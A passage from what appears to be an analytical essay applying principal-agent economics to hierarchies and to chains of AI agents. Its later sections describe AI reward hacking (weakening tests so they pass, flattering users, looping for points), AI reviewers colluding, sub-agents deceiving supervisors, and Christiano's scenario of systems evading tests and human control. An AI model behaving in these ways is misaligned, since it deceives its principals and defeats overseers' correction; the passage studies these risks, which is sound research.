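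If the directions are independent, the damage is much smaller. Each new measure keeps a component of cos 20° = 0.94 along the previous one and adds a component at a right angle to it. This second component points in a random direction, so it is as likely to help the principal as to hurt it and contributes nothing on average. The expected cosine after four handovers is therefore cos⁴20° = 0.78, which gives a share of 61%. With many tasks, almost any random direction is nearly at a right angle to f, so the actual result will be close to this average.

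With only two tasks, the outcome depends more on chance, because each measure can turn only left or right. Four random turns cancel exactly with probability 3/8, and all four are in the same direction with probability 1/8. If they cancel, the last measure points along f again and the principal can get the whole ideal surplus, even though every measure in between was distorted.

In the independent case, the chain behaves like Williamson's hierarchy, where a fixed fraction of the top's intentions is preserved at each handover. Here the angle determines that fraction, which is 88%. When the turns share a direction, the fraction lost varies between handovers. The second handover removes a third of what the first left, and the fourth removes almost nine-tenths of what the third left.

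Mixed cases fall in between. If the first two measures turn the same way and the last two turn independently, the expected cosine is cos 40° × cos²20° = 0.68, and 46% of the surplus remains.

### When each level sets its own rate

These shares assume that the last bonus rate is best for the principal, but the principal sets only the first rate. If each party treats its own bonus as the goal and assumes that whoever it pays will do the work, its best choice is to pass on a reward 0.94 times as strong as its own. The rates down the chain are then 0.94, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.78.

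If all the turns go the same way, a last rate of 0.78 is far too high. The last party's effort creates value equal to 27% of the ideal surplus but costs 61% of it, a net loss of 34%. The principal and everyone in the chain would together do better with no bonuses.

| Who takes the whole chain into account | First rate | Last rate | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.94 | 0.78 | −34% |
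| The managers, but not the principal | 0.94 | 0.47 | −6% |
| The principal, but not the managers | 0.21 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Everyone | 0.35 | 0.17 | 3% |

A principal that foresees the chain can avoid the loss by offering the first manager a much weaker bonus. It then keeps the 3%, the most that a measure at 80° can yield. Managers who look ahead also limit the damage, since each would otherwise pay for work that does little for their own measure.

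The same short-sighted rates are exactly right on average if the turns are independent. The last rate, 0.78, equals the expected cosine, so the chain produces the full 61% without anyone having to foresee it. If the turns cancel, the short-sighted rates are slightly too low, but they still produce 95%. A principal that has only seen independent errors could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe to let each level set its own bonuses.

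More generally, a bonus does more harm than good once its rate exceeds twice the best rate. This threshold falls as the last measure gets worse, from 1.88 at 20° to 0.35 at 80°.

### Why errors might share a direction

Errors are likely to go in the same direction if the same work is hard to measure at every level. A regional manager who cannot measure customers' trust probably has no better way to measure it in a single shop, and the shop manager probably has none for a single salesperson. Hofmann and Indjejikian (2018) report that firms tend to judge senior managers on broad financial measures and people at lower ranks on narrower ones, which may not be financial. The errors accumulate if each narrower measure omits a little more of the work that is slow to show results, but mostly do not if the measures are distorted in unrelated ways.

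A handover need not add error, though. A manager who earns a commission on sales can pay the next person a commission on sales too. The second measure then points in the same direction as the first, and the principal gets 88% however long the chain is. Depth matters only if something prevents managers from passing their own measure down. For example, a manager may be paid on regional profit, which nobody can trace to individual clerks.

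The 80° case also requires an unusual set of tasks. Suppose the principal values n tasks equally and no measure rewards harm. The worst measure then counts only one task, and the cosine of its angle is 1/√n. That angle is 45° for two tasks, 60° for four, and 80° for about 33. So in a job with only a few tasks, four handovers can produce an angle of 80° only if some measure rewards work that destroys value, as a commission on needless repairs does.

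Checks between neighbouring levels would not reveal the problem, because each manager who compares the next measure with its own finds an angle of only 20° and a share of 88%, which looks acceptable. To detect the problem, the principal has to compare the last measure with f. If the principal can set the last party's measure itself, again with an error of 20°, the share goes back up to 88%. If it sets only the third measure and leaves the fourth to a manager, the total angle is at most 40° and the share is at least 59%.

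Correcting the errors early also costs less. Suppose an auditor can measure the work that the chain wrongly encourages, so the principal can deduct for it from the last party's pay. After one handover, restoring the ideal incentives requires a bonus rate of 1.06 on the distorted measure. After four handovers that turn the measure in the same direction, it requires a rate of 5.8 and a deduction almost as large. If the measure is noisy, the risk premium grows with the square of the rate, so the later correction requires a premium about 29 times as large.

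All these figures rely on Baker's framework, which assumes that tasks are equally burdensome and don't interact. Schnedler and Budde showed that ranking measures by their angles can give the wrong order when these assumptions don't hold. The size and direction of each turn are also assumed, so we need evidence from real hierarchies to know which pattern is common.

### Growth targets in China

Chinese governments at every level announce targets for economic growth, and officials compete for promotion partly on the growth they deliver. The targets have not been binding since the market reforms, but officials still spend months preparing them. In *Target Setting in Tournaments*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) collected the targets of the central government, the provinces and the prefectures (the level below provinces), and found that lower levels of government set higher targets.

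| Year | Central target | Average provincial target | Average prefectural target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| 2008 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |

In the three five-year plans from 2001 to 2015, every province set a higher target than the centre. In three provinces with county data, the targets rose again from the prefectures to the counties.

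Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of promotion contests. An official's chance of promotion is their score divided by the sum of all contestants' scores. In the simplest version, the score depends on how far growth exceeds the target. A higher target lowers everyone's score, so each extra point of growth raises a score by a larger proportion, and officials work harder. But if the target is too high, some will drop out. The superior therefore sets the highest target at which they will all still compete. With fewer rivals, each official has a better chance of winning and will accept a higher target.

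Targets rise down the hierarchy because the contests get smaller. China has 31 provincial units, a province has on average 10 or 11 prefectures, and a prefecture has 8 or 9 counties. If the promotion rule is the same at both levels, the model predicts that provincial targets exceed the central one if and only if the country has more provinces than a province has prefectures. In a country with the same number of layers but five provinces of twenty prefectures each, targets would fall on the way down.

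Some of the evidence supports this. Across provinces, each additional economically important city is associated with a five-year target about 0.13 percentage points lower. The total number of cities has a much weaker effect, which is statistically significant only when Li and colleagues use the number of cities in 1956 to correct for reverse causality. In data on 517 contests between prefectural leaders, promotion also depends more strongly on growth where the province's target is higher, as assumed in the model.

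The number of rivals does not seem to explain the whole gap, however. In the simplest version of the model, with growth of 11% and the same promotion rule at both levels, cutting the number of rivals from 31 to 10 raises the best target by only about 0.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from the model's condition for the best target. The actual gap between the centre and the provinces was usually two to three points. The model could produce a larger gap with a different scoring rule, or if the central government gave growth more weight in promotions than provincial governments do. Li and colleagues also tested whether local governments set high targets to attract money from above or to signal loyalty, and found no support for either explanation. Their 2019 published version keeps the contest explanation.

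The gap also shrank without any change in the number of layers. In May 2014, Xi Jinping announced a "New Normal" of slower growth, and growth was to count for less in officials' evaluations. Between 2012 and 2015, the average step from the centre to the provinces fell from 3.7 points to 1.3, and the step from the provinces to the prefectures fell from 2.2 to 0.5. The size of each step evidently depends on what the top level rewards as well as on the structure below it.

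In terms of the calculation above, the Chinese targets are more like an increase in the bonus rate than an increase in the angle. Every level used the same measure, economic growth, so passing the targets down did not change the angle, but it did increase the pressure to raise growth. This can still do harm if growth was a distorted measure at the start. At an angle of 45°, for example, the best bonus rate is 0.71, and any rate above 1.41 is worse than no bonus. A chain that amplifies incentives can therefore destroy the surplus without adding any distortion.

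The targets probably changed what officials did. Within provinces, a one-point higher annual target went with about half a point more growth and about one point more growth in electricity use, which is harder to fake. Chen disputes the view that the targets are only guidelines and attributes more than 80% of their measured effect to real economic activity. Neither finding measures how much other work suffered. Li and colleagues mention pollution, excessive energy use and weak provision of education as likely side effects, but did not test whether these were worse where the targets had risen most.

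Other research shows that Chinese officials do divide their attention strategically. Cao, Weng and colleagues, in *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, studied daily air quality in prefectures whose officials had to meet a minimum standard but cared more about growth. The air became significantly dirtier once a prefecture was certain to meet its target. The multitask model predicts this neglect, but the study compares days within a prefecture, not chains of different lengths.

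An extreme target can also do great harm without a chain to amplify it. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, examined grain targets that the central government assigned directly to most counties from 1958. They estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, because it prompted officials to take too much grain.

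### Dividing a bonus in Sierra Leone

In *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in Sierra Leone that varied which layer of a national health programme received the reward. Part-time health workers in the programme visit households in their villages. Each supervisor trains and advises about eight workers, goes with them on some visits and helps them win the community's trust.

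The researchers randomly divided 372 health units into four groups. In three of them, each visit that a worker reported by text message earned a bonus of 2,000 leones, about $0.25. The bonus went entirely to the worker in one group, entirely to the supervisor in another, and half to each in the third. The fourth group had no bonus. To discourage false reporting, the researchers checked a quarter of the reports with the households. They measured the actual number of visits in a separate survey.

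| Who received the bonus | Visits per household in about six months | Share of visits reported | Extra visits per 2,000 leones spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | 23% | – |
| Worker | 7.4 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Supervisor | 7.5 | 41% | 3.2 |
| Both equally | 8.7 | 51% | 5.4 |

Splitting the bonus increased visits by 61% more than giving it all to one side. Deserranno and colleagues report the same figure in the 2025 published version. Part of the cost advantage comes from workers who made visits without claiming the bonus, and a programme could not fairly rely on workers doing that.

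The group in which only supervisors received the bonus comes closest to a chain of incentives. The researchers told these supervisors that they could pass some of the money on to their workers to encourage more visits. Few did, and transfers averaged less than 10% of what the supervisors earned. When asked why, 75% said that paying workers for more visits was inappropriate, and 55% said that the workers would not trust the promise. The chain calculation assumes that each manager sets the next person's bonus, which these supervisors hardly did. Instead, they gave more training and advice, which made the workers' time more productive. The split bonus did best because each side's effort made the other's more productive.

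Visits did not get worse as they became more frequent. In the split-bonus group, they lasted as long as in the no-bonus group and covered 15% more health topics. Workers did not neglect poorer households, and more households said they trusted their health worker. The rewarded and unrewarded parts of the job may have been complements here, since a worker with better training can make more visits and better ones.

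The experiment showed that a layer can weaken a measure when the person who reports the output doesn't receive the bonus. Only workers could report visits, and reporting was a nuisance where phones and networks were unreliable. When the supervisor received the whole bonus, workers reported only 41% of their visits, so the supervisor earned about 820 leones per visit instead of 2,000. In Baker's terms, underreporting shortens the measure's vector but doesn't necessarily change its angle, and a principal could offset the shortening with a higher rate. If workers reported only the easiest visits, the angle would change too.

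Every unit had one supervisor, and both layers were paid bonuses based on the same count of visits. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a second or third supervisor would have added distortion. Testing this would require varying how many people in turn can redefine the measure, while keeping the work the same and judging the outcome by what the person at the top wanted.

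## Which assumptions hold when the agents are AI systems

The agents in the economic models work for pay, dislike effort and risk, and can turn down a job. An AI system earns nothing, and a company can run it without offering it terms. Researchers nevertheless use these models to study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) began this work by comparing contracts to the reward functions that train AI systems.

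A complete contract would set a reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, cannot verify others and find it too costly to cover the rest. Designers of reward functions face similar limits. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it learned to circle a group of targets for points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want designers to look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best imperfect contract.

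Recent work still uses the principal-agent framing, for instance *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). But *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly explored what incomplete contracts imply for large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind most current AI agents. To know which economic results carry over, we have to check whether each part of the economic models has a counterpart in AI systems.

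### Rewards in training, instructions in use

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward function is the performance measure. After training, users usually direct the system with written instructions, and the system receives no reward.

An instruction affects an AI system because training has made the system likely to follow instructions, not because the instruction offers a bonus. A user who writes that a task is extremely important may change what the system does, but this does not raise a bonus rate, so Baker's formulas cannot predict the effect. The same is true when an AI system divides a job among other systems, since it normally gives them instructions and has no control over how they were trained.

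An AI agent often takes instructions from a party that did not set its rewards, and the two parties may want different things. Phelps and Ranson reported in 2023 that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Those models are now old, but the possibility of conflict does not depend on them.

Instructions can still differ from what the principal wants. A system told to make all the tests pass might weaken the tests instead of fixing the program. The distortion angle therefore has a counterpart in both training and use, but the bonus rate has one only in training. A principal that can only give instructions can't respond to distortion by lowering the bonus rate, so it has to ask for something else or check the work.

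### The parts of the models

| Part of the models | During training | While the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A score, which costs the principal nothing to award | None |
| Cost of effort | Penalties that the developer adds | Computing costs, which the operator pays |
| Competition between tasks | Yes, if improving one behaviour worsens another | Yes, within a fixed limit on time or length |
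| Risk aversion | None in standard methods, which maximise the average score | No pay at risk |
| Option to refuse | None | Refusals learned in training |
| Private information | Yes | Yes |
| Limited liability | No fee to collect | Applies to the firms involved |
| Side payments | No money, but systems could learn to help each other score well | Favours, or agreement without any payment |

Rewarding an AI system with a score costs the principal no money, so some of the losses in longer hierarchies disappear. AI systems run by one company do not keep the margins that reduced production in the price chain. They also cannot pay a fee in advance, but none is needed, because the fee only recovered the intermediaries' profits. If different companies own the systems, those companies charge prices and can go bankrupt, so the earlier results apply to them. These companies may also be liable for what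 their systems do. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses this liability from a principal-agent perspective.

Economists would often solve incentive distortion by selling the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the AI equivalent as giving a system all the human values relevant to its work. They suggest that a social network might reward its photo-tagging system partly for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. This reward would cover more of what people value, but specifying those values would still be difficult.

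A human agent can refuse a job, so the principal must pay enough to make it worth accepting, including compensation for effort and risk. Some AI systems also refuse requests, but they do so because of their training, and offering a higher reward in the instructions would not persuade them in the way the models describe. The principal therefore doesn't have to compensate an AI system for an unpleasant or risky task. But the principal also loses a source of information, because a human who demands more pay may be revealing that the job is harder than the principal thought.

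#### Effort and competition

The bonus rate matters in Baker's model because the agent weighs the reward against the cost of effort. Without such a cost, multiplying every score by ten would not change which behaviour scores highest. Developers often add a similar cost by penalising a system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If the penalty is ½β|a|², the system chooses a = (b/β)g, so halving the bonus rate b has the same effect as doubling β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward as a contract and the LLM as the agent, and uses a related entropy term to discourage the LLM from concentrating on a few answers.

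Unlike a worker's tiredness, though, such a penalty burdens no one. Baker's formula for the best bonus rate therefore applies to AI systems only if the penalty matches a real cost, such as that of the computing power the work uses.

Tasks can compete even if effort has no disutility for the agent. An answer cannot be both very short and complete in every detail, and a system with ten minutes to write a program may have to choose between adding features and testing them. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares such constraints between properties of an output to the substitutes and complements in multitask models. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car whose designers can easily reward a fast journey but not cooperation with other drivers. The designers may have to keep the reward for speed low so that a weak, unreliable reward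 for cooperation still affects how the car drives.

The case for weak incentives also assumes that the agent willingly does some work on the unmeasured task, which a stronger bonus would displace. The AI counterpart is good behaviour that the system already shows before the new reward is added, perhaps learned from human text. If the system shows no such behaviour on the unmeasured task, a weaker reward has nothing to protect.

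#### Risk

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score and does not trade any of it for a more predictable score. The insurance part of the theory therefore doesn't apply, and the only remaining loss is from distortion. In Baker's model, the share of the ideal surplus achieved is then cos²θ, however noisy the measure is.

This changes which measure a principal should choose. The shop owner in the earlier example should always pay a risk-neutral manager on profit instead of sales. By the same reasoning, a developer should prefer a broad but noisy measure of a program's usefulness over a precise count of the tests it passes.

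Noise still makes good behaviour harder to identify in training. Doubling the standard deviation of the scores roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell which of two behaviours is better. A broad measure may therefore be impractical if results are rare or take months to arrive.

A system can learn to exploit an error that a reward function makes every time. If the function always gives long answers too much credit, for example, that error belongs in the measure's effect vector g and counts as distortion rather than noise, so more data will not average it out.

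Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument against giving two agents the same task also fails without risk aversion, because it depends on the extra risk premium. There may be other reasons to give each AI system a separate job, such as making errors easier to trace.

#### Private information and collusion

The assumption that the agent has private information carries over most directly. An AI agent that edits a large program has access to the files, the test results and its own intermediate steps, while the user may see only a short summary. Like the agent in Baker's 1992 model, the system may have information about when an action will raise the performance measure without adding value.

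Principals also have ways to learn about AI systems that employers lack with workers. They can keep complete logs, run the same system a thousand times on the same task, and change one reward while holding everything else fixed. A developer could use this to test whether rewarding one task affects a second task as much as rewarding the second affects the first, which the field experiments on workers and teachers could not test. More speculatively, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might signal that it is aligned, because a less aligned system loses more from human intervention. But they note that a system could exploit this by asking for help only where it has little to lose.

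Side payments need not involve money. A system that reviews another's work could approve it in return for approval of its own, if the exchange serves both systems' goals and they have some way to keep the bargain. Collusion may not require a bargain, since two copies of the same model may share a blind spot that leads one to approve the other's mistake without gaining anything by it. Tirole's reward for honest reports has no effect on such a reviewer. A separate check, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, could still catch the mistake if the checker does not share the blind spot.

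### How aligned systems can lose value

If a sub-agent shares the objective of the principal at the top, Holmstrom and Milgrom's shared-objective case applies and incentives cause no loss. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make a similar point in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* about a supervising AI agent that assigns subtasks to others. Even if the others have seen different information, that isn't a problem in itself, because agents whose incentives are fully aligned will report truthfully. The paper's concern is agents that acquire goals of their own and deceive the supervisor.

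Truthful reports are not always enough. Suppose a supervisor wants a login page to be fast and secure, but asks a sub-agent only to make it faster. A sub-agent that optimises only that instruction may remove a security check, and so could one that shares the supervisor's objective but does not know what the check is for. Any loss in a chain of aligned systems must therefore come from each one optimising the proxy it was given or from information lost along the chain.

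The principal can find out which problem it has by telling the sub-agent what the check does and repeating the task with the same instruction. If the sub-agent keeps the check, the missing information caused the loss. If it still removes the check, the principal has to change the objective.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a system fully optimises an objective that omits something people value. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each. The system's proxy objective includes only J < L of them. Because resources are limited, the system can increase some attributes only by reducing others. The system receives no payment and has no cost of effort that would make it stop optimising.

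One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose that the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the service starts with high diversity and well-being.

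| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the neglected attributes are plentiful, so the system improves the service by trading some of them for revenue and engagement. Later, further trading makes the service worse, but the proxy keeps rising. A designer who tested the system only early on would see the proxy and true utility rise together.

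Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually push utility below any given level, under two conditions. Moving far enough from the current state in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition restricts where the result applies. In the example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so utility ends only about 2 below its starting level.

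One remedy is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then also a gain in utility. The other is to let a person update the proxy or switch the system off as conditions change. In the example, stopping halfway gives the best possible result. This second remedy works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, lets the person intervene, and does not destroy omitted attributes without improving its proxy. If it might destroy them this way, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

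These remedies require a lot of knowledge. To stop halfway, the designer must know how much well-being is left and how valuable it is, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe well-being as extremely hard to measure. They also acknowledge that making a system preserve a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why a fixed proxy can fail than for showing how to correct it.

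### The multitask model of AI evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting gaps in its evaluation. Their system divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and brevity. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the principal values the total Σwᵢgᵢ(eᵢ). The evaluation covers only K of the dimensions. The system acts as if it were maximising the same total with different weights:

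- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension it omits

Here rᵢ is the weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour instead of the principal's objective. The omitted dimensions always have the lowest weights relative to the principal's. Since the budget is fixed, extra effort on some dimensions means less effort on others. Wang and Huang prove that the omitted dimensions never get more effort than they should, and that they always get less if every dimension has the same production function.

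The proof is sound given these weights, but Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that reward hacking follows from axioms no alignment researcher should deny. One of these axioms is that an evaluation always has fewer dimensions than quality does. This axiom alone does not imply distortion. If a single score equalled Σwᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), a system that maximised it would do exactly what the principal wants, even though the score has only one dimension. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score controls only one direction, but the principal doesn't need to control any other if that direction is the right one. Budde made the same point about performance measures.

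Nobody knows how to build such a score for a complicated job, so some distortion is likely. The conclusion depends on how poor the available scores are, and that can't be established by an axiom. The formula for the weights is also an assumption. It includes the principal's true objective in the system's behaviour from the start, but training has to put it there, often using the same imperfect scores.

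#### Predicting which dimensions suffer

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, Dᵢ, equal to the system's weight on a dimension divided by the principal's weight on it. Developers can often calculate how a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) responds to each dimension, so they could estimate the index before releasing a system. For example, if the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user and too little to accuracy, the index predicts that the system will flatter users.

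Wang and Huang state that, if every dimension has the same production function, a covered dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. A counterexample has gᵢ(e) = 2√e, three equally valuable dimensions, a budget of 3, λ = 0.5, and evaluation weights of 1.2, 5 and 0.

| Dimension | Distortion index | Effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.58 | 1 |
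| 3 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

The first dimension has an index above 1 but gets only about a third of the effort it should, because the second takes most of the budget. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The index still ranks the three dimensions correctly, so it could help developers decide what to check first.

#### More tools

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse as a system gains tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Each tool adds a dimension of quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools create about 33 dimensions and 100 tools create 2,575. An evaluation that covers three dimensions per tool would cover 92% of them with 10 tools but only 12% with 100.

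This assumes that the same fraction of tool pairs interacts however many tools there are. If each tool interacts with only five others, there are 3.5 dimensions per tool, and the evaluation covers 86% of them whether the system has 10 tools or 100. Wang and Huang rule out the case with no interactions but do not consider the case where each tool has a fixed number of them.

Lower coverage also does not always increase the loss. Suppose again that gᵢ(e) = 2√e, with all dimensions equally valuable and λ equal to 0.5. When half the dimensions are covered, each covered dimension has a weight of 5 in the evaluation. The table shows how much of the ideal value the system produces as coverage falls.

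| Share of dimensions covered | Each covered dimension keeps its weight | The evaluation keeps its total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% | 71% | 42% |
| 1% | 90% | 14% |

If each covered dimension keeps its weight as coverage shrinks, an evaluation that covers almost nothing has little influence, and the system mostly follows the principal's objective. If the evaluation instead keeps its total weight, that weight falls on fewer dimensions and the loss grows. Wang and Huang's claim is therefore most plausible when a few scores dominate training. (In both columns, the share is the cosine of the angle between the system's weights and the principal's.)

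They suggest testing it by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the quality of work that the evaluation omits. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that above some level of capability a system will use part of its budget to make its output harder to evaluate.

### Does economics support worry about AI?

In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of human control. Machine learning would make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profits or fewer reported crimes, than to pursue what they actually want. Systems that sought influence might also learn to pass whatever tests people set, until people could no longer remove the systems.

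The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that the large literature on agency problems gives no support for such a disaster. Most of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, and these agents typically earn only modest rents. Hanson finds it plausible that a principal who gets twice as much from an agent also loses about twice as much. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

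Christiano answered that the models assume a perfectly rational principal too. If the principal cannot follow the agent's reasoning, the effect is much the same as if the agent had private information. In his version of the monarch example, a neighbouring kingdom gets much cleverer advisers, so the child has to rely more on its own advisers to keep up and gradually loses influence to them. He worried less about people becoming poorer in absolute terms than about their losing their share of control over the future. Agency models measure the rents that agents earn but mostly leave out what agents later do with them.

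Hanson responded that some models do combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge additional rents. He asked for concrete models in which a gap in intelligence creates large losses.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They concluded that Christiano's scenario doesn't conflict with the literature, since it requires only ordinary rents that AI systems later use to gain influence. They thought the literature was almost uninformative about sudden accidents. Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out a system that finds a harmful action nobody foresaw. They thought extending the models would not help much, because the result would follow directly from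 the actions the modeller chose to include. They were more hopeful about using new models to estimate the rents that AI systems could earn, perhaps in computing power instead of wages.

Hanson objected that human agents also surprise their principals, and that if such surprises explained many real failures, economists would have added them to their models. He pointed out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions.

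In the padding example from Baker's framework, the agent can do real work or raise the measure in ways that add no value. Suppose a more capable agent finds more of these ways, each as effective as real work at raising the measure. The principal lowers the bonus rate if it knows about them and otherwise leaves the rate at 1.

| Useless ways to raise the measure | Share of ideal surplus if the principal adjusts the rate | Share if the rate stays at 1 |
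|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | −200% |
| 8 | 11% | −700% |

An informed principal never does worse than it would without the agent, because it can always set the rate at zero. In the standard models, this option limits the principal's losses however clever the agent is. An uninformed principal lacks this protection. If any given amount of work is also half as burdensome for the agent, both gains and losses double, as Hanson expected, so a principal that was already losing ends up worse off.

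The losses in this calculation are wasted effort. A cap on computing power would limit them, and a principal that saw its costs rise without any benefit would probably change the reward or stop, so the calculation is not a forecast. Neither limit would apply to an action that does serious harm before anyone notices. Hanson is right that the standard models don't predict a disaster, but they can't rule one out either, because they assume the principal knows what it is rewarding.

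*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the economics of principal-agent problems with the common law of agency, the legal rules for people who act on behalf of others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already argued that contracts between people work partly because of such rules. They compare a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room with a human paid to do the same. If someone puts a vase in the way, the robot may knock it over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. The human's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the human walks around the vase because breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or guilt. The economic models seldom include these pressures, and an AI system may not respond to them unless its designers find a way to make it do so.

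## What experiments with chains of AI agents show

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary how many times AI agents hand work to one another while the task stays the same. They mostly measure how much information survives, and there is much less evidence about neglected tasks or collusion. None appears to have varied the number of managers that each set a measure for the next, so nobody has yet tested directly whether incentive distortion grows with the depth of an AI chain.

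### Copying a finished message

In the simplest chain, each agent only restates what it received. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, generated briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. A model then rewrote each brief six times, working only from the previous version. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five formats tested. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

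These losses did not follow Williamson's rule that the same fraction survives every handover. When the small model wrote in JSON, a format with labelled fields, 80% of the facts survived the first handover and 75% survived all six, because the model lost most of the missing facts when converting prose into JSON rather than when copying the JSON afterwards. If each handover had preserved 80%, only 26% would have survived.

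Accurate copying also preserves mistakes, because an agent that sees only the previous message has nothing to check it against. Zeng replaced one name with a wrong one after the third handover, and the wrong name was still there after the sixth in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

Other chains have done much worse. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and suggests that such collapses require either a weak model or stages that transform the content instead of repeating it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that longer chains of translations degraded texts more. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along, and attributes the high accuracy of such chains to an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

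*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) looks for "attractors", stable forms towards which different texts drift as models retell them. If a chain has an attractor, its copying errors share a direction instead of cancelling out, like the measures that all turned the same way in the calculation with angles. The cause is different, though, because no agent improves its score by changing the message.

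The same is true of errors in repeated editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional domains. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions. These errors are a good reason to check delegated work, but they aren't incentive distortion, and the experiment did not vary the number of layers.

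### Handing over unfinished work

An agent that hands over unfinished work may not know which of its observations will matter. To measure what is lost in such handovers, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules for *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. A player scores from 0 to 5 marks in each "life". Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a note from the one before, of up to 300 characters, which is enough for a designer to state all the rules of a game.

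All six models did worse in a chain than as a single agent, losing between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent learned from its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. Scores still rose along the chain because each new agent added a life of experience, so the experiment does not show that longer chains perform worse.

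Liu used two more chains to find where the loss arose. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the other, it received a 300-character note whose writer could read the complete record. The table divides the loss into three parts for the ten games in which each model lost most.

| Source of the loss (marks out of 5) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
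| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing the record once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Writing each note from the previous note | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

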